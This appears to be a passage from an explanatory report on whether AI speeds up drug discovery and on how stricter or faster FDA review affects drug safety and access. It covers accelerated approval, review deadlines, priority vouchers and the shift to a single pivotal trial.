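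Zasocitinib is more fairly described as "AI-assisted" than "AI-designed", though that depends on how much of the work AI has to do for a drug to count as AI-designed. Some press coverage uses the stronger label, including BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds with machine learning and physics-based simulations, but scientists already knew the target, a protein called TYK2, and Bristol Myers Squibb has a drug, Sotyktu, that acts on it. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, has said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use" for the compound, which the company identified in 2020. Rentosertib has a stronger claim to be called AI-designed because its developers used AI to choose both its target and its structure.

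If the FDA approves zasocitinib on schedule, the drug will have taken about seven years from identification to approval, less than the median time for human testing and review alone. AI may explain some of this speed, but the target was familiar and the benefit shows within weeks, which would make any psoriasis drug of this kind quicker to test.

The FDA's records don't classify drugs by whether AI helped to discover them, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). Any announcement of the "first" approval of an AI-discovered drug will therefore depend on how the announcer defines "AI-discovered".

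### Do AI-designed drugs succeed more often?

A drug that fails in Phase 2 takes years of work without helping patients, so a better success rate could matter as much as a shorter timeline. The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Jayatunga and colleagues in *Drug Discovery Today*, which Boston Consulting Group summarises on its website. The paper covered 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, 21 of the 24 with Phase 1 results succeeded, or about 87%. In Phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded.

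These samples are too small to support firm conclusions. Even if the drugs were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 68% to 97% for Phase 1 and from 12% to 74% for Phase 2. The apparent advantage of AI-designed drugs in Phase 1 also depends on the baseline. *Redefining drug discovery* gives a historical Phase 1 success rate of 40% to 65%, which makes the AI-designed drugs look clearly better. But the FDA's public guide puts the share of drugs that move on from Phase 1 at about 70%, and the advantage over that figure could be luck.

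AI might help more in Phase 1 than in Phase 2 because it may be good at designing molecules without being better at choosing targets. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that success in Phase 1 depends mainly on the molecule, whereas success in Phase 2 depends on the biology of the disease and whether the target was right.

Bender and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation for the Phase 1 results. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, most AI programmes work with well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. The drugs might therefore have done well in Phase 1 even if companies had designed them without AI. A fair test would compare them with conventional drugs aimed at the same kinds of target.

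A more recent figure is more favorable to AI, though it also rests on limited data. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reported in November 2026 that 45% of drugs from biotechnology companies built around AI advanced from Phase 2, compared with 29% across the industry.

Several prominent drug candidates have failed or been discontinued. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug got no further than an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Singh reports that Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy. DSP-1181, an early AI-designed drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, appeared safe in Phase 1, but its developers dropped it. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that companies often make such decisions for commercial or strategic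 reasons, which better molecular design would not change.

More candidates are coming. IntuitionLabs cites a count of 117 AI-enabled treatments that had entered human trials, 60 of which had completed Phase 1. Isomorphic Labs, an AI drug discovery company, has raised at least $7.7 billion but has not yet tested a drug in people. If AI greatly increases the number of candidates, they will compete for the same hospitals and patients, which could slow recruitment.

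### How much time could faster design or faster review save?

Suppose a drug needs five years of early work, followed by the US median of 9.3 years from first human test to reimbursement, for a total of 14.3 years. Suppose also that the 9.3 years include 12 months of FDA review and nine months of waiting for payers, which leaves about 7.5 years for human testing. The table shows how much time different changes would save.

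| Change | Years saved | Share of 14.3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cut early work from 5 years to 18 months | 3.5 | 24% |
| Cut FDA review from 12 months to 2 | 0.8 | 6% |
| Make both changes | 4.3 | 30% |
| Cut human testing by a third | 2.5 | 17% |

The cut in early work matches what Insilico achieved with rentosertib, so AI may already be able to save about a quarter of the total time for some drugs. Speeding up the FDA's review would save much less. The 12-month review assumed here is longer than the FDA's actual median of 9.6 months, and cutting that median to two months would save only about 4% of the total. A failed first round adds 829 days, nearly three times the saving from cutting a 12-month review to two months, so getting approval at the first attempt could matter more than a faster review.

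These figures are rough, because the median times for each stage may not add up to the median total. For example, a drug with a typical review time may have had unusually long trials. The timelines also cover only drugs that succeeded, so they leave out the years companies spend on failures.

If early work took only 18 months in this example, the later stages, from the first human test to reimbursement, would also make up 86% of the timeline, up from 65%. Further improvements in AI design could then save at most another 18 months, unless AI also made trials shorter or more likely to succeed.

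Saving even a small percentage of the total time can be worth a lot. Companies have paid $100 million or more for vouchers that shorten the FDA's review target by four months, or nearly $1 million a day by Brown and colleagues' calculation. For patients with a fatal disease and no other treatment, ten months could decide whether they live to receive the drug.

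## Does slower or stricter drug review make medicines safer?

Requiring better evidence before approval protects patients, mainly from drugs that don't work. There is much less sign that patients benefit from a longer review of the same evidence. The United States has changed the standard of proof and the speed of review through separate measures. In 1962, Congress raised the standard of proof. In 1992, the FDA began to accept weaker proof for some urgently needed drugs, and Congress let the agency collect fees to hire more reviewers and decide faster.

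### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in Europe and elsewhere gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, caused deformities in thousands of babies born in the late 1950s and early 1960s, the Harvard Gazette recounts. The drug never went on sale in the United States because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the company for more safety data. The law gave her little help. An application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected, and the company had already given tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors in the name of research.

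Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962, which required companies to notify the FDA before testing a drug on people, show in well-controlled trials that it worked, and wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. Proving that a drug works takes most of the time and money, but thalidomide is a poor argument for requiring that proof. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, and a trial of its effectiveness would have revealed the harm only if the trial had included women in early pregnancy.

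In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated what the 1962 drug amendments had cost consumers. Peltzman used the growth of the drug market before 1962 to predict that about 40 new drugs a year would have appeared without the amendments, much as before. Companies actually introduced about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman found little sign that the missing drugs were mainly useless, and estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on medicines.

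Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and also fell in other countries. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which didn't yet require proof of effectiveness. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Something besides the law, perhaps a shortage of easy discoveries, must therefore explain much of the American decline. The law could still have had a sizeable effect, because the decline was larger in the United States than in Britain.

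Peltzman also judged a drug's worth partly by whether doctors kept prescribing it after gaining experience with it. But doctors often can't tell from their own patients whether a drug works, because many people recover anyway. After 1962, the FDA had expert panels re-examine products it had cleared on safety alone since 1938, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective. Many of these were combinations or variants of older medicines, so the count doesn't directly test Peltzman's claim about new drugs. It does show that the market had failed to remove many ineffective products.

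Anyone estimating what patients lost also has to assume that the drugs that never appeared would have been roughly as good as the ones that did, which nobody can check.

### What happened when the FDA accepted less evidence

Accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on a surrogate endpoint, comes closer to an experiment. The company must run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit, and the result shows which early approvals were mistakes. The FDA created this route during the AIDS epidemic, when patients were dying while promising drugs were still in trials. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reviews the route's record for the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), which assesses the value of medicines.

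Accelerated approval had large benefits. It gave patients early access to HIV drugs and to imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one kind of leukaemia. Merck says its cancer drug Keytruda reached patients about three years sooner than it would have under the ordinary rules. According to one estimate in the ICER paper, early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each.

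The FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021, and half of them converted to full approval, after a median of 3.2 years. Many of the others still had trials running, so they were not all mistakes. A smaller group with longer follow-up gives a better idea of the error rate. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, tracked the 52 new cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. By April 2025, 33 had full approval for their original use, 11 had lost approval for it, and eight were undecided, so a quarter of the settled cases had ended in withdrawal.

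Only two of the 52 drugs left the market for safety reasons, so the usual mistake was to approve a drug that didn't help enough. That still hurts patients, who suffer side effects without enough benefit and may miss a better treatment. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a study of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. It found that 17% of cancer patients who received a drug with accelerated approval received a product that companies later withdrew.

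Sometimes a surrogate endpoint improves while patients get worse. Oxbryta, a pill for sickle cell disease, won accelerated approval in 2019 because it raised patients' haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Later data linked it to more of the painful crises that damage organs and to a higher risk of death, and Pfizer withdrew it in 2024. The FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed tumour growth. Four later trials failed to confirm a benefit, and patients didn't live longer, partly because the treatment caused deaths.

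A surrogate can also fail to predict benefit for a whole class of drugs. In large randomised trials, eight antibodies for Alzheimer's disease cleared amyloid plaque from patients' brains, but only two showed any sign of slowing mental decline.

Even full approval doesn't guarantee that a drug has been shown to lengthen survival or improve quality of life. Of the cancer drugs that the FDA first approved between 2013 and 2017 for delaying the disease's progression and later gave full approval, a third had shown neither benefit. Some of them may still help. Trials often let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug once their cancer progresses, which makes any difference in survival harder to see.

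### Collecting the evidence later

Early approval is riskier for patients when companies are slow to finish confirmatory trials, which test whether the drug actually helps. In 2022, the inspector general of the FDA's parent department found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished trials had missed their original completion dates. The FDA approved Folotyn, for a rare lymphoma, in 2009, and its confirmatory trial is due to finish in 2030. One reason for the delay is that doctors could already prescribe the drug, so patients had little reason to join a trial in which they might not receive it.

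Companies don't necessarily fill the gap in evidence on their own. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* (Skydel, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues, 2019) looked at 37 drugs that the FDA had approved without asking for any new clinical studies. The companies later ran 600 trials of these drugs, but only 72 tested exclusively the use that the FDA had first approved. For 14 of the 37 drugs, no trial did so. Most of the 600 trials explored new diseases, and the typical trial enrolled 44 people. Requiring evidence for approval therefore gets companies to answer a question that many would otherwise leave alone, as the economic models of testing predict.

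Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval in late 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before granting it, and has a faster procedure for removing drugs that fail. Under the old procedure, the FDA took 30 months to remove Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, over the company's objections. It removed Pepaxto, a cancer drug, in seven months using the new procedure.

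Withdrawals of cancer uses had already become more common, with six between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since then. The average time to withdrawal was 9.5 years in the period up to 2013 and 3.2 years in the decade after. Part of that fall may be an illusion, because a recent approval counts toward the average only if the FDA or the company has already withdrawn it.

### Elevidys

In other cases, the regulator receives the later evidence and sets it aside. Duchenne muscular dystrophy progressively destroys the muscles of children, nearly all boys, who lack the protein dystrophin. The gene therapy Elevidys makes their cells produce a shortened form of it. In 2023, the FDA granted Elevidys accelerated approval for young children who could still walk, using the shortened protein as the surrogate endpoint. The treatment cost $3.2 million per patient.

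In the confirmatory trial, children on Elevidys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale and those on placebo by 1.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Treated children did better on some secondary measures, such as how fast they could stand up, but the researchers hadn't designed the trial to test those. Parents and patient groups considered these gains meaningful. The FDA gave Elevidys full approval for patients who could walk and accelerated approval for those who couldn't.

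Several patients then died of acute liver failure. The FDA skipped its usual withdrawal procedure and demanded that the manufacturer, Sarepta, stop shipping the therapy. After families protested, the agency let treatment resume for patients who could still walk.

A stricter standard would have kept Elevidys off the market, but it probably wouldn't have exposed the deaths in advance. If a treatment kills one patient in 1,000, a trial that treats 300 people has a 74% chance of recording no deaths from it, and one that treats 1,500 still has a 22% chance. Few trials for a rare disease get anywhere near 1,500 patients. Elevidys's trial could show how large the benefit was, which families needed to know before they accepted that kind of risk.

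### What faster review did to safety

The 1992 Prescription Drug User Fee Act lets the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications. In return, the agency agreed to meet fixed deadlines for nine out of ten applications. The median review took 26.6 months in the years before the law and 9.9 months in the decade after 2012, according to Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers (2024), in *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*.

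Economists treat the law as a natural experiment because it made reviews faster without changing the ordinary standard of proof. A shorter review isn't necessarily less thorough, since a larger staff could spend as many hours on an application while leaving it in the queue for far less time. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) reports that the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. However, accelerated approval, which allowed weaker evidence, began only weeks after the law passed, so a simple comparison of drugs from before and after 1992 mixes the effects of faster review and weaker evidence.

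Two economic analyses reached different conclusions about whether faster reviews led to more harm. Olson (2008), in *The Risk We Bear*, found that drugs with faster reviews had more reports of serious adverse reactions. Grabowski and Wang (2008), in *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, used the same kind of reports and adjusted for how many people took each drug, how novel it was and which disease it treated. They found no link between these reports and review speed.

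These reports of suspected drug reactions are weak evidence for either conclusion, because nobody has to prove that the drug caused the reaction and people's willingness to report changes over time. In Canada, the number of reports rose by 799% between 1998 and 2011 while prescriptions roughly doubled, and medicines can't have become dangerous enough in 13 years to explain the difference.

Withdrawals are a firmer measure of safety, but they are rare. Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, counted the drugs that Canada approved between 1990 and 2009 and later withdrew, almost all for safety reasons. The share withdrawn stayed between 3.9% and 4.4% in every five-year period, although Canada introduced its own user fees in 1994 and approval times fell markedly after 2006. Each period had only five to seven withdrawals, so even a doubling of the underlying risk might not show up. Lexchin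 also suggests that if Canada was getting better at spotting dangerous drugs after approval, a constant withdrawal rate could mean that the review before approval was becoming less strict.

### The dispute over deadlines

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, looked for harm from drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline. The FDA risked losing fees, and therefore staff, if it missed too many deadlines, but it had much less reason to hurry once a deadline had passed. Carpenter's later study of 1,034 drugs confirmed that the deadlines affected when approvals came. For priority drugs, which have a six-month deadline, approval became about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth. Approvals did not bunch this way before 1992.

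The 2008 paper reported that 14% of drugs approved just before a deadline were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a new boxed warning, the most prominent warning on a US drug label. The figure for other drugs was 3%. FDA staff challenged the data. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reported that the agency's own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among the near-deadline drugs, but not enough to rule out chance. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said that the agency could always refuse a drug whose safety it doubted.

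Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings and said the FDA had missed some too. The corrected rates were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The gap remained after the corrections, but it is based on only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so moving a few drugs between groups could erase it.

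In 2012, Carpenter and colleagues repeated the analysis with 337 drugs. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high for drugs approved within two months of the deadline, and the odds of a new boxed warning were 3.3 times as high. They suspect that review suffers in its final stage, when officials settle the wording of the label and plan how to manage known risks.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli say the 2012 data contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious differences between the drugs. After they corrected the data and adjusted for those differences, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also challenged the 2008 paper.

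A separate group, Downing and colleagues (2017), found a similar pattern in 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 32% of the drugs had at least one new safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a boxed warning or an FDA safety notice. HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics* reported that drugs approved near a deadline had 1.9 times as many events as other drugs, and drugs with accelerated approval had 2.2 times as many. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as those with longer reviews.

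The fastest reviews did not have the worst results, which suggests that speed itself isn't the danger. A more likely explanation for the problems with near-deadline drugs is that reviewers quickly approve drugs with clear evidence, while difficult applications take all the available time. Many near-deadline drugs would then have had more problems under any timetable. Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing near-deadline drugs with drugs that had reached the same stage of review before 1992, and the near-deadline drugs still had more problems. A deadline effect is therefore plausible, but it isn't established, because there were so few serious events and the data are still disputed.

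More recent work hasn't settled the question. Hagan, Ender and colleagues (2021), in *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies*, studied 83 antibody drugs and found no link between later boxed warnings and either review time or any expedited pathway. But 63% of the antibodies with accelerated approval had received a safety warning of some kind, compared with 34% of the rest. The sample was small, and it missed some of the worst cases because it excluded antibodies that companies had already taken off the market.

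### Why safety warnings are hard to interpret

Almost all of these studies compare drugs that differ in more than their reviews. The FDA gives its fastest reviews to drugs for serious diseases, which often have stronger side effects and sicker patients. For example, *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, a study of US approvals from 1999 to 2018, found in a simple comparison that drugs with priority review were more likely to have serious safety events. After the analysis accounted for other characteristics, the main factors associated with these events were long-term use and a boxed warning at approval.

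Time on the market also matters. In Hagan's study, antibodies with a new boxed warning had been on sale for a median of 16 years, compared with just over three years for those without one. Every antibody that had been on sale for more than eight years had received some kind of safety warning. Comparing old and new drugs without accounting for time on the market could therefore make almost any recent policy look safe.

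The number of warnings a drug receives also depends on how closely it is studied. In Mooghali's sample of cancer drugs, 26 of the 33 that earned full approval had received new warnings or precautions, compared with three of the 11 that lost their original approval. More patients probably took the fully approved drugs, and companies kept studying them, so the extra warnings don't mean they were more dangerous. When the FDA required a confirmatory trial to include safety analyses, 12 of 13 drugs later received a safety action, compared with 24 of 39 without that requirement.

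A new warning can reduce harm, because doctors learn which patients should avoid the drug. A regulator may issue many warnings because its approval process is lax or because it monitors drugs closely after approval, and the number of warnings doesn't show which.

A 2007 law that gave the FDA more power over drugs already on sale raises the same difficulty. *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions* covers 560 drugs approved between 2001 and 2019. Within five years of approval, the FDA had taken safety action on 20.7% of drugs approved before the law and 14.4% of those approved after it. After adjustment for differences between the drugs, the estimate instead suggested earlier action under the new law. Either result could be due to chance, and it isn't clear whether fewer actions or earlier ones would be the better outcome.

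### Weighing earlier access against harm

Patients as a whole might have gained from faster review even if it let through some harmful drugs. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to new drugs under the 1992 law was worth between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated the harm at no more than about 56,000 years of life, based on drugs that companies submitted under the law and later withdrew for safety reasons.

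That limit is deliberately pessimistic, since it attributes all the harm those drugs did to the law, as though a slower FDA would have stopped every one of them. Vioxx, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, is the best-known withdrawal of the period. Millions of people took it before the danger became clear, and a few more months spent reviewing the original application might not have revealed it.

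The estimate of the benefit is less certain. Philipson and colleagues estimated the gains to consumers and companies in money, then converted the total into years of life, rather than counting patients who lived longer. The figure for harm also leaves out injuries from drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings. Even so, the faster reviews would have done more harm than good only if the benefit were much smaller than estimated or the omitted harm were very large.

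### How strict should the standard be for each disease?

Drug trials usually limit an ineffective drug's chance of passing by luck to 2.5%. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked whether the same limit suits every disease. In a trial of a given size, a lower limit means that fewer ineffective drugs are approved but more effective ones are rejected, so the best limit depends on how bad each mistake is.

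They choose the threshold and the size of the trial that minimise the total expected harm to patients. In simplified form, the quantity to minimise is

p × α × A + (1 − p) × β × B

where p is the probability that the drug is ineffective, α is the chance of approving it if it is, and A is the harm that would follow. β is the chance of rejecting an effective drug, and B is the harm of going without it. To set the costs, they used US data on how much death and disability each disease causes.

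As a simplified example, suppose half of all candidate drugs work, and the trial is large enough to detect 90% of the working drugs at the usual 2.5% threshold. If the trial's size stays fixed, the best thresholds are as follows.

| Harm of approving a useless drug, compared with rejecting a good one | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Resulting chance of rejecting a good one |
|---|---|---|
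| Ten times as bad | 1% | 18% |
| Three times as bad | 2.5% | 10% |
| Equally bad | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| One-tenth as bad | 18% | 1% |

On these assumptions, a regulator that uses 2.5% for every disease treats a wrongful approval as three times as bad as a wrongful rejection, whether the patient has acne or a fatal cancer.

Isakov and colleagues calculated a best threshold of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few effective treatments. That is about ten times the FDA's usual threshold, so by this measure the usual standard is far too strict for pancreatic cancer. A patient who is likely to die within a year loses little by taking a drug that turns out to be useless, but could lose a great deal if the regulator rejects one that works. For prostate cancer, which many men live with for years, the best threshold was 1.2% to 1.5%, so by the same measure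 the usual standard is slightly too lenient.

These numbers depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Isakov and colleagues assume that a drug entering the trial is as likely to work as not. If 80% of candidates were useless, the best threshold in the "equally bad" row of the table would fall from 5.3% to 2%. A lenient threshold might also lead companies to bring forward more weak candidates, since these would have a better chance of approval. The calculation counts harm to patients but not the money that they and their insurers would spend on useless drugs.

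Relaxing this threshold differs from accepting a surrogate endpoint because a survival trial with a 25% threshold still measures what patients care about, and further trials can correct a lucky result. If a surrogate doesn't predict that outcome, as amyloid plaque has mostly failed to predict mental decline, a larger trial will measure the drug's effect on the surrogate more precisely without showing whether the drug helps patients. For a deadly disease, a regulator may do better to accept more uncertainty about survival than to demand near-certainty about tumour size.

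Together, the studies support adjusting the standard of proof to the severity of the disease, and requiring a prompt confirmatory trial whenever the regulator approves a drug based on a surrogate endpoint. They offer little reason to delay a completed application if the regulator has enough reviewers and can spend extra time on difficult cases without losing funding.

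## Can drug approval be made faster without weakening the proof?

Some reforms speed up approval by removing waiting or unnecessary studies, with little loss of evidence. Others save time by accepting less proof that a drug works. The US government tried both kinds in 2025 and 2026.

In August 2026, Epstein and Niazi proposed that regulators separate essential requirements from wasteful ones by naming the uncertainty that each resolves. The same study can be wasteful for one drug and essential for another. A biosimilar, for example, is a close copy of a biological medicine already on sale. Doctors know that the original works, so the open question is whether the copy is close enough. Laboratory comparisons and a study of how the body absorbs the copy can detect differences that a large trial would miss because patients vary so much. With a new Alzheimer's drug, their other example, the open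 question is whether patients decline more slowly. Clearing amyloid plaque has mostly failed to predict that, so a long trial is hard to avoid.

The rule doesn't determine how much certainty is enough, so two regulators can agree on what they would learn from a second trial and still disagree about whether it is worth waiting for.

### Priority vouchers

In June 2025, the FDA announced vouchers that would cut its review of selected drugs to one or two months, down from 10 to 12. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists five qualifying priorities, including unmet medical needs, domestic manufacturing and affordability. Companies with vouchers can submit their applications in parts, and senior officials discuss each drug with its reviewers. The FDA counts the one or two months only from the final submission, so some of the time saved comes from leaving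 out work that reviewers have already done.

Officially, drugs with vouchers must meet the same legal standard of evidence as any other drug, but reviewers may examine that evidence less carefully. PBS's *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* reported that officials had told staff reviewing an anti-obesity pill that they could skip certain regulatory steps to meet the deadline. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor, said that the FDA couldn't do its usual detailed review in one or two months and lacked the resources to try.

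By mid-November 2026, 22 drugs had received vouchers and 12 of them had won approval. They include a gene therapy for inherited deafness and a cholesterol pill. It is too early to say whether the short reviews missed anything, because safety problems often take years to emerge and 12 approvals are too few to show a modest increase in risk.

One voucher drug, Tzield, took longer than it would have on the ordinary timetable. Tzield is an antibody for type 1 diabetes, and its maker applied to sell it for recently diagnosed patients. According to an FDA memo, the application already had priority review, with a decision due in January 2026, when the agency gave it a voucher that neither the company nor the reviewers had requested. A major amendment to the application then moved the deadline to April.

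The reviewers concluded that Tzield helped children keep producing their own insulin, as measured by C-peptide, a surrogate endpoint. They recommended accelerated approval with stronger warnings, and the company had already started its confirmatory trial. But Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting head of the drug centre, objected at three meetings of the senior officials' council, citing risks including cancer and reactivation of the Epstein-Barr virus. In April, Høeg refused to approve the drug, and the FDA let the deadline pass to consult outside advisers in public.

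Høeg then left the agency. Her concerns may have been reasonable, but the next acting head found no written analysis from her in the file to weigh against the staff's. The new acting head called off the public meeting and backed the reviewers' unanimous recommendation in June, almost five months after the original deadline.

Critics also objected to how the FDA chose drugs for the scheme. CSPI (2026), a consumer advocacy group, counted 10 voucher drugs from companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. This doesn't prove favouritism, because affordability was one of the official criteria. Psychedelics are a clearer case of political direction. In April 2026, President Trump ordered the FDA to give vouchers to psychedelics that met the programme's criteria, and the agency awarded three within six days. A politically chosen drug may still be a good one, but reviewing it quickly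 takes up staff time that could have gone to drugs for other patients.

Reuters reported in November that the FDA had shelved the scheme. Companies could still apply but their applications did not advance, according to BioSpace's summary of the report, *FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*. The FDA had awarded no vouchers since May, when Marty Makary, the commissioner who created them, resigned. An FDA spokesperson told BioSpace that work under the scheme was "ongoing". Five of the 12 approvals came after Makary left. The senior officials' council didn't vet the two most recent, so the agency could finish those two reviews without the council.

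### What a second trial adds

Makary also changed how much proof the FDA normally asks for. For decades, its default was two pivotal trials, the main tests of whether a drug works. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced that one trial would now be enough if other evidence supported it.

At the usual 2.5% threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial and about a 0.06% chance (0.025 × 0.025) of passing two independent trials. Prasad and Makary express these chances as 250 in 10,000 and 6 in 10,000.

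The share of approved drugs that don't work also depends on which drugs companies choose to test. Suppose 1,000 drugs reach their final trials, and the trials pass 90% of those that work. Suppose also that the supporting evidence is favourable for 90% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't, whatever the trial result.

| Evidence required | Approvals if half the drugs work | Share useless | Approvals if a tenth work | Share useless |
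|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trial | 450 good, 12.5 useless | 2.7% | 90 good, 22.5 useless | 20% |
| One trial and supporting evidence | 405 good, 2.5 useless | 0.6% | 81 good, 4.5 useless | 5.3% |
| Two trials | 405 good, 0.3 useless | 0.1% | 81 good, 0.6 useless | 0.7% |

If half the drugs work, requiring a second trial prevents the approval of about 12 useless drugs but also blocks 45 effective ones that fail it by chance. If only a tenth work, a single trial is much less reliable, and a fifth of the drugs approved on that basis are useless.

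The FDA's draft guidance of June 2026 warns that the usual 2.5% threshold may be too lenient for a drug that seemed unlikely to work before the trial, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). A looser threshold may be acceptable if earlier evidence is strong. The draft isn't binding, and the law firm suggests that companies ask for examples of when a stricter or looser threshold would apply.

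Supporting evidence can include trials of the drug in a related disease, results from similar drugs, or data on how the disease develops without treatment. Its value depends on whether it adds anything new. If a company picked a drug because of a persuasive theory about the disease, that theory is already part of the reason to expect the drug to work, so counting it again after the trial would make the case look stronger than it is.

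A second trial can also catch mistakes not caused by luck. A single large trial with a threshold of 0.06% would protect against lucky results as well as two ordinary trials do. But if patients in that trial could guess which treatment they were getting, enrolling more of them wouldn't solve the problem. A separate trial with different doctors and hospitals might expose it. Prasad and Makary reply that two badly designed trials can mislead as easily as one, for example by comparing the new drug with an outdated treatment. They expect reviewers to examine a single trial more closely.

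The FDA also has to count failed trials. A company that ran two trials of a useless drug would have a 4.9% chance of at least one success, nearly double the chance with one trial. The draft guidance says that a well-run trial showing no effect could cast doubt on a positive one, unless the difference has a compelling explanation.

Fewer trials usually mean fewer patients, which makes rare harms like the Elevidys deaths even harder to find before approval. The FDA can still ask for more trials when safety is in doubt.

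### How much time would one trial save?

Dropping the second trial saves the most time when a company would have run it after the first. Many companies run both at the same time, as Generate Biomedicines is doing for its asthma antibody, and dropping one then mainly saves money and the time needed to find patients. Prasad and Makary estimate that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million. *From Signal to Certainty*, a paper on the lung disease COPD, gives a lower median cost of about $19 million and an average length of 38 months for Phase 3 trials.

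*Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) found that 69.4% of the new drugs approved in 2024 already relied on a single trial. In 2016, 59.1% had relied on three or more. The new one-trial default can directly affect only a minority of drugs, though Prasad and Makary argue that stating it openly will encourage companies that were unsure what the FDA would accept.

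Some of the criticism concerned how the FDA made the decision. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, asked whom the agency had consulted and what data the decision was based on (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). Richard Pazdur, who briefly ran the drug centre, said the change and the way the agency announced it contributed to his departure. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the scientific factors in the article reasonable but wanted more detail.

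*From Signal to Certainty* supports flexibility about the number of trials if companies collect good evidence after approval and regulators make them finish the work. Companies have missed deadlines for confirmatory trials under accelerated approval, which is a reason to set start and completion dates for post-approval studies before waiving the second trial.

### Starting human trials sooner

Operation TrialBlazer, the HHS plan launched in June 2026, deals mainly with the period before and just after a company applies to test a drug in people. Some of its reforms sacrifice almost no evidence or safety. The FDA is clarifying what a first trial requires, so that companies don't develop a full commercial manufacturing process for a drug that may fail in its first few dozen volunteers. Companies will also be able to reuse data from a well-understood manufacturing method instead of repeating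 the tests for each product. HHS is considering a rule to have one ethics board review a trial for all participating hospitals, which would remove duplicate reviews while keeping the safeguard.

Cutting animal tests involves more of a trade-off. Developing a single antibody drug may use hundreds of animals, and companies have usually tested conventional small-molecule drugs in two species before giving them to people. The FDA now wants the amount of testing to depend on the risk. A drug from a familiar class might need tests in one species or none, while an unfamiliar drug for healthy volunteers would need more testing. Under Epstein and Niazi's rule, a company should be able to drop an animal study if human data already provide the same information. The danger is that a drug that looks familiar could have an unexpected effect that only tests in a second species would have revealed.

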